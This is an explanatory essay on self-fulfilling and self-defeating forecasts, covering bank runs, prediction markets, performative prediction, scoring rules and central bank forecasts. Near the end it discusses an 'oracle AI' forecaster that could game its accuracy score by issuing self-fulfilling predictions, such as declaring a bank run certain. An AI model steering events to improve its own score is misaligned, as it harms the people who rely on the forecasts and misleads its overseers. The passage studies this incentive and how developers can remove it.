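# Published forecasts that change what they predict, and the actors who exploit them

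## What happens when a forecast is made public

People who read a published forecast about themselves may act differently, and their actions can make the forecast come true or keep it from coming true. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have written about this since at least the 1930s under several names, the best known being the self-fulfilling prophecy.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) coined that phrase and explained it with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so when enough of them believe the rumour and ask for their money, the bank fails. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right all along.

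A warning can also prevent what it warns of. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. The economist looks wrong, but the prediction would have come true if it had not been published.

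Merton's parable of the bank describes a real mechanism but exaggerates how often it makes a healthy bank fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner 2026) uses records of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that failing banks had rising losses and weakening solvency, enough that simple figures from their published accounts predict failure well. Runs were common before the United States insured deposits, but they mostly happened at banks that were already in trouble. A Richmond Fed summary of the research gives an estimate that fewer than 8% of the banks that failed in that period could plausibly have been solvent until a run brought them down. Runs also hit sound banks. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) cites an analysis of the panic of 1893 that could not distinguish banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from banks that came through unscathed.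 In the 1930s, solvent banks could survive even a suspension because they kept the confidence of their large depositors, who had better information than the small ones.

### What makes a forecast reflexive

Philosophers call forecasts of this sort reflexive, though they have had some trouble defining the term precisely. George Romanos proposed in 1973 that a prediction is reflexive if how it is formulated and disseminated helps cause it to come out true or false. Its content alone is not enough, since a prediction of a bank's collapse can affect the bank only if people learn of it. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) kept the emphasis on dissemination and treated formulation as part of it, but objected that Romanos seemed to require that spreading the prediction be sufficient to settle the outcome.

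Kopec's counterexample to the sufficiency test is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins come up for him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine and will lose only if all ten coins come up for Smith. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but the prediction still fails the sufficiency test for being self-fulfilling because it has not guaranteed his win. The test must be wrong, since almost nothing in social life would pass it.

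Kopec's remedy was to define a reflexive forecast as one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. The forecast is self-fulfilling if publication makes the event more likely and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. The effect can be large or small, and unlike Merton's prophecies, the forecast need not start out false.

The same idea applies to probability forecasts, a case Kopec left for later work. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if no forecast is published, a forecaster publishes 60%, and the reaction raises the chance to 70%. The forecast is self-fulfilling, but it is now ten percentage points too low. The response function *f(p)* gives the probability of the event once the forecast *p* is public, so here *f*(0.6) = 0.7. A forecaster who wants to be right after publication needs a fixed point, a number for which *p* = *f(p)*.

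### From forecast to score

Suppose that Buck's economist works for an agriculture ministry, which publishes her estimates of next year's harvest and the resulting price on a Monday morning. A grain trader's software extracts the figures within a second, and the trader sells wheat futures (contracts to deliver wheat later at a price fixed now). A large grower hears the figures from a paid adviser by lunchtime and switches some fields to barley. A tenant farmer sees them in the weekly paper, but he has already planted and can't respond. The harvest comes in smaller than forecast, and the ministry records the difference as an error.

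Actors can exploit a ministry's wheat price forecast in several ways. A trader can sell before growers have read it, which is front-running in a wider sense than the legal one. A group of growers can distort the forecast by sending the ministry false acreage figures. A merchant with large enough silos can change the actual price by holding grain back until the price suits a bet. A minister who has promised voters the forecast price can treat it as a target and buy up wheat to reach it, after which the price carries less information about supply and demand (a Goodhart effect). The actors best equipped to do any of this are optimisers, meaning funds, firms, campaigns or states that can quickly turn one forecast into many actions that serve their own ends.

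Even when no one interferes, a forecast's accuracy score is hard to interpret. The ministry's records show an error although the reasoning was sound, while the rumour about Merton's bank would be scored as fully accurate. King and Mertens, writing on the ethics of prediction, point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, so nothing prompts anyone to correct them.

Kopec worked out what this does to someone who is testing a theory. Three people, A, B and C, will choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst's hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and on the strength of it she predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction to herself, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false. A win for X is then evidence for the hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Now she announces the prediction over a loudspeaker, and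 everything depends on how the three react:

- The announcement makes B vote for X outright. The probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio falls to 2.
- A votes first and openly, and B and C both back X whenever A has chosen Y. The probabilities are 3/4 and 1, the ratio is 3/4, and a win for X now counts *against* the hypothesis.
- A votes first and openly, and B and C join A whenever A has chosen X. The probabilities are 1 and 1/4, and the ratio rises to 4.

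Kopec admits that these are toy cases. But they mean that a forecaster's record on reflexive questions is hard to interpret without knowing how the audience behaved, which scorers rarely know.

### What publication adds to private knowledge

If each of a bank's thousand depositors gets a letter warning that the bank is weak, and each believes nobody else got one, some will take their money out. If the local paper then prints the same warning on its front page, the depositors learn nothing more about the bank, but each now knows that the others have seen the warning, and that the others know this too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. It gives even a depositor who thinks the warning is wrong a reason to withdraw their money, because if enough others withdraw theirs, the bank will run out of cash whether or not the warning was right.

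Biggs describes a bank run as a loop. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second sees the withdrawal, comes to the same belief and withdraws too, and each withdrawal makes the next more likely. Withdrawing is also the safer choice, since a needless withdrawal is a nuisance but waiting too long can mean losing everything. Biggs contrasts this with driving on the left in Britain, where each driver keeps left because the others do, and everybody understands this. In his account, a self-fulfilling prophecy requires at least some of the people involved to misunderstand what is happening, as depositors do when they take the bank's collapse as proof that it was insolvent all along.

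The depositor who queues without believing the warning is more like the driver, and she is hard to fit into Harel's account. Harel makes a fair but minor objection to definitions such as Kopec's, which is that publication can alter an outcome without anyone reacting to the forecast. A scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a certain group of journals, and publishes the prediction in one of them, adds one to the count and may thereby make himself right. Harel's remedy is to require that people react to a belief that the prediction inspired. Our depositor believes only that other people will act on the prediction, not that it is true. Harel's wording covers her only if read loosely, but that reading is worth adopting because a trader who profits from a public forecast may be in the same position. He need not think the forecast is correct as long as he expects other people to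 act on it.

Publicity can also calm people. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence, lists public signals of strength among the ways runs on strong banks typically ended, along with help from other banks, capital injections and temporary halts to withdrawals.

### Official numbers, market prices and AI forecasts

The oldest public forecasts come from institutions or models, such as a weather service's temperatures, a central bank's inflation figures, or an election model built on polls. Somebody chose the assumptions behind them, and most readers never see those assumptions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how, in 2024, the polls did not move towards Kamala Harris after her party's convention, and Nate Silver's election model counted this in Donald Trump's favour.

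A prediction market produces its forecast through betting. The exchange sells contracts on an event. A "Yes" contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. If "Yes" trades at 62 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to collect 70 cents on average for every 62 she spends, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 50% buys "No" and pushes the price of "Yes" down. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that this trading is the reason for reading a price of X cents as a probability of X%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) traces a contract on Polymarket, one of the best-known exchanges, from the written definition of the event through trading to settlement, the decision about what happened and which side gets the money.

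The press publishes market prices as forecasts, although no forecaster writes them. Presidential election contracts were trading near 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that news coverage often reports such prices directly as probabilities. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes major outlets citing the odds as a live indicator of public sentiment.

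Market prices translate only roughly into probabilities. According to *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025), the price is strictly a *risk-neutral* probability, roughly the one at which the bet would be fair to somebody who cared only about average winnings. Many traders care about other things. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a Bitcoin owner who buys a contract that pays out if Bitcoin falls. She wants insurance and may well pay more for it than she thinks the bet is worth. Prices can also become outdated when news breaks and nobody trades, and one large order can shift them when there are few standing offers.

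*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, reports that prices in political markets sit too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70 cents tends to happen more than 70% of the time. In weather markets shortly before the event, prices are too far from 50%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that while Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both listed the 2024 election, the price of a Trump victory averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi. It also notes that in the same period a single trader with several accounts built up a Trump position on Polymarket that press coverage put at more than $30 million. The timing does not establish that this trader caused the price gap, but a newspaper reader who saw "60%" could not tell how much one person's money had affected the figure.

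AI forecasters, the newest kind, are systems built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text). They research a question and return a probability. "AI forecast" here means a forecast made by an AI system, on any subject. These systems need no traders, so they can give a probability, accurate or not, where no market exists. They may still depend on markets, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis on training these systems, uses market prices as the best available approximation to the true probabilities wherever it does not use the actual outcomes. A distorted market price could therefore distort an AI forecast.

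### Rain and umbrellas

Merton's example of a forecast that does not change what it predicts was the return of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers publish. A forecast of rain cannot change the rain either, but it can lead people to buy umbrellas and shopkeepers to raise the price. A forecast that it will rain on Saturday is therefore not reflexive, but a forecast that umbrellas will cost more that day may well be, even if both are based on the same weather bulletin.

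On Kalshi, people bet money on tomorrow's highest temperature in a given city, and they can read every public weather forecast before they do. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that the market prices were more accurate than the public forecasts in nearly every city. The margin was largest in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York in winter, when the hard part is timing the arrival of a cold front. The paper also cites a 1984 finding that orange juice futures anticipate frosts in Central Florida. Traders who expect a frost can buy juice before it comes, even though they cannot prevent it.

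A commuter and a shopkeeper read the same free rain forecast. It may help the commuter stay dry, but the shopkeeper, who has umbrellas in stock and a few hours' start, may have doubled the price of the last one by the time she tries to buy it. A public forecast may therefore mainly benefit the few readers who are in a position to act on it.

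## When a public forecast can still be correct, and who chooses among several

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can try to allow for the reaction before publishing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces doubts about this approach to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. Two papers published in 1954 showed that his claim was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both papers concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast remains correct after everybody reacts to it.

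Suppose a motorway has a 90% chance of jamming on a Friday evening if nobody warns the drivers. A traffic service publishes a forecast *p*, and the higher it is, the more drivers stay at home, so that the chance of a jam becomes *f(p)* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If the service publishes its private estimate of 90%, so many drivers stay at home that the chance falls to 36%. If it publishes 36% instead, fewer stay at home and the chance is 68%. For the forecast to be correct after publication, *p* must equal 0.9 − 0.6*p*, and the only solution is 0.9/1.6, or 56.25%.

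### Why a correct number usually exists

On a square graph, the published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting chance of a jam runs up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The response function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge, where the forecast is 0, the curve can't be below the diagonal because no probability is negative. At the right edge, where the forecast is 1, it can't be above the diagonal because no probability exceeds 1. If the curve has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, *p* = *f(p)*. For forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that both 1954 papers used.

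Without the condition about breaks, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose the highways authority closes a slip road whenever the published forecast is above 50%. The chance of a jam is then 90% after any forecast up to 50%, and 20% after any forecast above it. Every forecast up to 50% is therefore too low and any higher forecast is too high, so the service has no correct number to publish.

In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Barrow, of the University of Sussex, objected that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete choices. A driver either sets out or stays at home. The objection seems weak when thousands of drivers each change their plans at a different forecast, because the traffic then changes in steps too small to matter. It is much stronger when many people switch at the same number, perhaps because they all obey one authority or use the same app. Making the switch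 slightly more gradual doesn't help much. If the authority closes the slip road gradually as the forecast goes from 49% to 51%, the chance of a jam changes without a sudden jump, and a correct forecast exists at about 50.1%. But a service that publishes whole percentages has to choose between 50%, after which the chance of a jam is 55%, and 51%, after which it is 20%.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a reply to Simon, argues that the burden of his proof is not really mathematical. This is fair, because the theorem is sound but whether it applies to a given audience depends on how people behave. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.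 Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually" in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. To publish such a prediction, a forecaster also has to find it.

### What the forecaster has to know about the audience

To arrive at 56.25%, the traffic service must know how likely a jam is without a forecast and how many drivers each extra percentage point keeps at home. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises the same objection to Grunberg and Modigliani's market. Their forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers believe public forecasts, because the correct forecast depends on that degree of belief. If only half the drivers believe the traffic service, its response function is roughly 0.9 − 0.3*p* and the correct forecast is 69%. If the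 service wrongly assumes that all drivers believe it, it will publish 56%, and the chance of a jam will be 73%.

Mistakes of this kind can have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended the analysis in 1964 to farm markets in which growers plant according to the price they expect, so that prices swing from one harvest to the next. The swings die down if public forecasts are perfect, but the price never reaches its equilibrium if they are imperfect.

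Later work on expectations relaxes some of these demands. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error, and the forecaster doesn't know how far the public believes the forecasts. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far the public believes it. This is because the group's expectations correct themselves, as when drivers who expected an empty road and met a jam expect more traffic next time.

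If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private one is. For example, if depositors will do whatever they expect the others to do, a private forecaster has very little basis for predicting what they will do, but an announcement they all believe can determine it. Credibility limits what the forecaster can do. Palacio-Vera adds that a forecaster who knew exactly how far the public believed the forecasts could issue a false public prediction while holding a correct private one. He presents this as a point about method, but traders could exploit it.

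These results describe two simplified types of people, but real audiences include both. A report of heavy traffic leads some drivers to give up their trips and others to leave earlier, and a report of queues at one bank may frighten its depositors and reassure those of its rival.

### Retraining a model that changes its own data

Computer scientists met the same problem when they deployed predictive models. Engineers normally fit a model to past data and assume that new data will be similar. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and three colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and let the data depend on the model in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that followed, uses the 2020 paper's example of a bank. If the bank's model gives a customer a high risk of default, the bank may charge her more interest, which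 makes default more likely. The bank might handle this by making a separate forecast for each interest rate. But customers may also change how they pay their bills to lower their predicted risk, and then the patterns in the old data no longer hold.

The survey separates two goals for the engineer. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that appears while it is in use. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, used in its place, would make a smaller error on the data that then appeared. Stability is fairly easy to check because it needs data from only one model in use, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under all the models the bank never tried. Neither property guarantees the other, although stable and optimal models can be close together under stronger assumptions.

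If the error measure is squared error, a stable forecast of a single probability is a fixed point, and the traffic service can find its fixed point without learning the response function. It publishes 90% for one season, counts the jams, then publishes the observed rate, 36%, for the next season, and repeats the process. If each season has enough Fridays to measure the rate accurately, the forecasts run 90%, 36%, 68%, 49%, 61%, 54%. Each error is 60% as large as the one before, and after ten revisions the forecast is within about 0.2 percentage points of the fixed point, 56.25%.

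Retraining works here because changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the chance of a jam by less than one point. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that *f(p)* = 1 − *p*, forecasts starting at 90% would alternate between 90% and 10% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct. If they reacted more strongly still, small errors would grow. Kehrenberg and colleagues give similar conditions for models with many parameters: repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is curved enough and neither it nor the data changes too sharply when the model changes. An ordinary iterative method is guaranteed to reach the *optimal* model only if the curve of error against model is bowl-shaped (convex), which is a much stronger requirement.

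The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory and react to each new model as if it were the first. That assumption is doubtful for a traffic service. Drivers who sat in a jam in a season when the forecast was 36% may stop reading forecasts, which would move the fixed point that the service is retraining towards.

### Valid forecasts that are uninformative or harmful

Retraining can't help the service when the slip-road rule makes any number it publishes wrong. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster who randomises can always find valid forecasts of social events, however the audience responds.

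A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo uses a stronger standard, *multicalibration*, which also requires forecasts to match outcomes within chosen groups, such as wet Fridays or Fridays before a holiday. Each requirement is a test, and the forecaster decides in advance which tests to pass. If the only test is that the average forecast equals the average outcome, the standard reduces to the one that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, had in mind.

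The method uses an algorithm designed for a contest between a forecaster and an opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule, the opponent sees the resulting forecast and chooses the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts so that its average error on every test becomes small whatever the opponent does. An audience can't be harder to forecast than such an opponent, so the forecaster can run the same algorithm on real people. After *n* rounds the forecaster has *n* rules, and for each new case picks one at random and publishes the number it gives. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The method works even if the response function has breaks, wherever they occur.

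On the slip-road motorway, the service could publish 50% on about 44% of Fridays and 51% on the rest. There would be jams on 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. The forecasts would average 50.6%, and there would be jams on 50.6% of all Fridays. Perdomo's worked guarantees are for tests that change smoothly with the published number, and such tests barely distinguish 50% from 51%, so the service would come close to passing them. But a driver who reads "50%" faces a 90% chance of a jam. Anyone who knew the authority's rule could work this out from the published number, while everyone else would have a forecast that was valid on average but badly wrong on each Friday.

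Perdomo's theorem covers only forecasts that affect outcomes without changing people's recorded characteristics, so it excludes the bank customers who change their payment habits to suit the model. It also needs many rounds in which people respond in the same way, and each round is a real forecast with consequences. This might work for traffic or hospital admissions, but it is little help to someone forecasting a single referendum.

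Perdomo's other main result concerns yes-or-no outcomes. A forecaster who is multicalibrated against a set of alternative models is also performatively stable, so none of those alternatives would do better on the data that the forecasts produced. Yet the same forecaster may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may even have the worst possible performative error. For example, if the audience makes any forecast come true, so that *f(p)* = *p*, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which outcome will occur, although one who always said 0% or 100% would never be wrong.

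Perdomo concludes that the older standard of validity ignores what a forecaster could achieve by steering events. But steering events to make forecasts accurate isn't obviously better for the audience. If whatever a school predicts comes true, it gets a perfect score for accuracy whether it predicts that every pupil will graduate or that none will. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can give those pupils extra help, and such districts hope those forecasts turn out wrong.

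A valid forecast can also do direct harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment in favor of comfort care, and the patient dies. The hospital records a correct prediction, although the patient might have lived with treatment. The example illustrates how this harm could occur but isn't evidence of how often it does.

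### Several correct forecasts

The response curve can meet the diagonal more than once. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most depositors relax and the chance of a run is 10%, but if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%.

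Putting the middle fixed point at 50% simplifies the arithmetic. When a forecaster reports a fixed point *p*, the event happens with probability *p*. The error is 1 − *p* if it happens and *p* if it doesn't, so the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

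All three forecasts are honest and correct. A publisher who wants to be accurate has a reason to avoid 50%, but is free to choose between a forecast that means the bank will probably survive and one that means it will probably fail. An editor who cares about the depositors will publish 10%, but one who has bet against the bank's shares will publish 90%, and later checks of the paper's accuracy will find nothing wrong.

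Forecasts can also settle on one of several correct values without anybody choosing it. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI after each round of forecasts, as the traffic service did. In the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a first forecast of 55% leads to a slightly lower rate of runs, the next forecast is lower again, and the sequence drifts down to 10%. A first forecast of 65% drifts up to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is also correct, but even the smallest error in either direction leads away from it. So a small difference in the first published number, perhaps due to how somebody cleaned the data, can determine whether the rate of runs ends up at 10% or 90%.

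It is much less clear how often real events have several fixed points. The bank records studied by Correia, Luck and Verner suggest that most failing banks were in trouble before any run, and a soothing forecast may have no effect on a bank with heavy losses. Depositors may also read conflicting forecasts in two newspapers. The example is most plausible when people mainly want to do what others do, there is one prominent forecaster, and nothing else forces the outcome.

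Fybish and Susnjak report a disagreement, set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, over how modellers should handle this sort of influence. One view is that they should welcome it and steer towards good outcomes. The other is that they should model people's reactions and cancel them out. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since the first lets values shape a model in ways that can damage its credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The second view is particularly hard to follow when there are several fixed points, because a newspaper that corrects for its readers' reactions still has three correct numbers to choose from.

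### Why paying for accuracy does not keep a forecaster honest

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives forecasters their best average score, by their own estimate, when they report what they believe. The best-known example is squared error, often called the Brier score (lower is better). If the event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how wrong the report is. When a forecast has no effect on the event, the forecaster can reduce only the second term, and does so by reporting *q*.

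With feedback, *q* becomes *f(p)* and the report affects both parts of the expected squared error. A slightly wrong report may then have a lower expected error if it makes the event easier to predict. For the traffic service, with *f(p)* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, the expected squared error is 0.9 − 2.4*p* + 2.2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545.

| Published forecast | Chance of a jam after publication | Expected squared error |
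|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 0.5220 |
| 56.25% | 56.25% | 0.2461 |
| 54.5% | 57.3% | 0.2455 |

If the service publishes 54.5% instead of the correct 56.25%, a few more people drive and the chance of a jam rises to 57.3%. That is further from 50%, so jams are slightly more predictable, and the resulting gain in score outweighs the penalty for the 2.7-point error. At the best-scoring report, the error *p* − *f(p)* equals the slope of the response function times the report's distance from 50%, unless the report is 0% or 100%. Here that is −0.6 × 0.045, or −0.027. The incentive to misreport therefore disappears if the audience doesn't respond or if the best report is exactly 50%, and it grows as the response gets stronger and the forecast moves further from 50%.

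The distortion barely matters in the traffic case, but it matters more in the bank example. Under the response function that Oesterheld and colleagues give, the fixed points at 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. If the newspaper instead announces a run with 100% certainty, the chance of one is 94.6% and the expected squared error is only 0.054, the lowest of any possible forecast. A forecaster who cared only about its Brier score would therefore tell depositors that a run was certain.

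Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any report short of complete certainty, there's a response function that makes that report the only fixed point, yet a different report scores better. If the response function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, again setting aside reports of complete certainty. They also simulated 948 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of different outcomes are about 1.41 apart. The simulated audiences are highly simplified, but the results suggest that the errors needn't be small.

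For a yes-or-no event, if there is a known limit on how strongly the audience can respond, it is possible to design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring report as close to correct as desired. However, the stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this closeness. When there are several fixed points, a rule of this kind still rewards the forecaster for picking one at an extreme.

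All this assumes a forecaster who knows how the audience will respond and exploits it, which may seem far-fetched for a traffic service. The paper was written with a more capable forecaster in mind, an "oracle AI" that only answers questions about the world. Some researchers have proposed this design as safer than an AI that acts by itself. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the same worry. In the story, a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and the people around it begin to argue about whether a system trained only for accuracy might end up making self-fulfilling predictions. The system would not need a goal of gaining power or money to do this, because a more predictable world would be enough to improve its accuracy.

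Whether a real system would learn this depends on its training. An AI forecaster can't improve its score by influencing events if its training questions were settled before it answered. The incentive appears when developers train a system on live questions and reward it for the outcomes that follow its published forecasts. Even then, Oesterheld and colleagues show, a developer can remove the incentive by holding the outcome probabilities fixed during each adjustment to the forecast. Under suitable conditions, the forecast then settles at a fixed point. Which one it reaches depends on accidents such as where training began, and the system doesn't choose one to suit its score.

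Prediction markets perform fairly well in the same analysis. If each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point, because no single trader gains much by using the price to influence the event. A trader large enough to move the price alone is in much the same position as the newspaper.

### Biased forecasts at a central bank

A forecaster who knows only roughly how a powerful reader will react has a different reason to misreport. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) consider a central bank whose staff forecast inflation and whose policymakers use the forecast to set interest rates. The staff want only to minimise squared error. They know the policymakers' target and how inflation would develop if the policymakers did nothing, but they aren't sure how strongly the policymakers will respond.

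Suppose inflation is heading for 5% and the target is 2%. Policymakers see the staff's forecast and lower inflation by some multiple of the gap between the forecast and the target. If the staff know the multiple is 1, their best forecast is 3.5%, because policymakers will respond to the 1.5-point gap by lowering inflation 1.5 points, from 5% to 3.5%. This forecast is a fixed point, like the traffic service's.

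If the multiple is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it is still 1 on average, and a forecast of 3.5% would still be right on average. But a forecast further from the 2% target causes a bigger reaction, so uncertainty about the reaction's strength makes inflation more volatile. The staff can reduce this volatility by forecasting closer to 2%. Their best forecast is about 3.41%, after which inflation averages 3.59%. They deliberately forecast nearly 0.2 points too low on average because this gives them a smaller average squared error than an unbiased forecast would.

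The policymakers in this example take the forecast at face value, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias remains even if policymakers understand exactly how the staff construct the forecast. The bias disappears if there is no uncertainty about the policy response or if the forecast doesn't affect policy. This bias can arise even if the forecast is never made public, because one reader who sets interest rates is enough.

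Economists usually take persistent bias in forecasts as a sign that forecasters either are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point to the inflation forecasts in the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets American interest rates. Ten-year averages of the forecast errors show lasting bias that changed direction more than once between the 1970s and the 2010s. The relationship between the forecasts and actual inflation also changed. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, when the forecast was one percentage point higher, inflation tended to be about one point higher too. By the middle of the 2000s, inflation tended to be lower when the forecast was higher, and later the relationship was indistinguishable from zero.

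The feedback model can produce patterns like these, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that it's the only explanation. Many economists treat Greenbook forecasts as conditional on an assumed path for interest rates, in which case the staff aren't trying to anticipate the committee's reaction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that the staff choose that path with economic conditions in mind and then adjust the figures by judgement, so the forecasts may include some anticipation. The Greenbook record doesn't show whether they did. The theoretical point is more certain. An outsider who finds a steady bias in forecasts that guide policy can't conclude from the bias alone that the forecasters were incompetent, or that they had any aim other than accuracy.

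## How much published forecasts have changed what they predicted

To measure how far a forecast changed an event, researchers need to know what would have happened if nobody had published it. Biggs describes three ways to find out. One is an experiment, such as a 1960s study in which researchers told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential, then later compared those pupils' results with their classmates'. Another is a natural experiment, in which people in real life acted on a belief that turned out to be false. The third is to follow people over time and use statistics to separate the effect of a belief from the facts behind it. Most of the experiments on forecasts concern elections and opinion polls. For epidemics and AI, it is much harder to tell whether people acted because of a forecast or would have done the same without it.

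### Bandwagons and underdogs

In a *bandwagon effect*, people move towards the side that a poll or forecast shows to be ahead, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. They may want to be on the winning side, take its popularity as a sign that it is right, or find it more comfortable to like an outcome that seems bound to happen. In an *underdog effect*, people move towards the side that is behind, which makes the forecast self-defeating. People may also keep their opinions and change only whether they vote. The leader's supporters may stay at home because they think the race is won, and the other side's because they think it is lost, so the effect can go in either direction.

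Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested the bandwagon effect on opinions about policy. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote in a referendum for each of three policies: cutting troop numbers in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and using public money to pay for election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, each person read that a certain percentage of Americans supported the policy, and then answered again. The researchers chose the percentage at random, from 20% to 80%. Reading 80% instead of 20% raised a person's support by about 8 points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, but the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that the effect was largest for free trade because the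 issue cut across party lines and many people had no firm view on it.

They conclude that polls can produce "opinion cascades", but their own figures suggest that the effect would fade. A 60-point difference in the published number moved opinion by 8 points, so each extra point of reported support added about 0.14 points of real support. If a poll overstated support by 20 points, real support would rise by 2.7 points. An accurate second poll would report only that rise, which would add less than half a point. Repeated polls might have a stronger effect than one, but the experiment couldn't test this because it showed people a single figure and questioned them again immediately.

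In another experiment, described in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018), people who saw a poll about what others thought held much the same opinions as people who didn't. On vaccination, however, people who changed their idea of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority, which is some sign of a bandwagon effect. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) presents further evidence that news reports of the public's policy preferences can reinforce them, but only under some conditions.

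### Win probabilities and turnout

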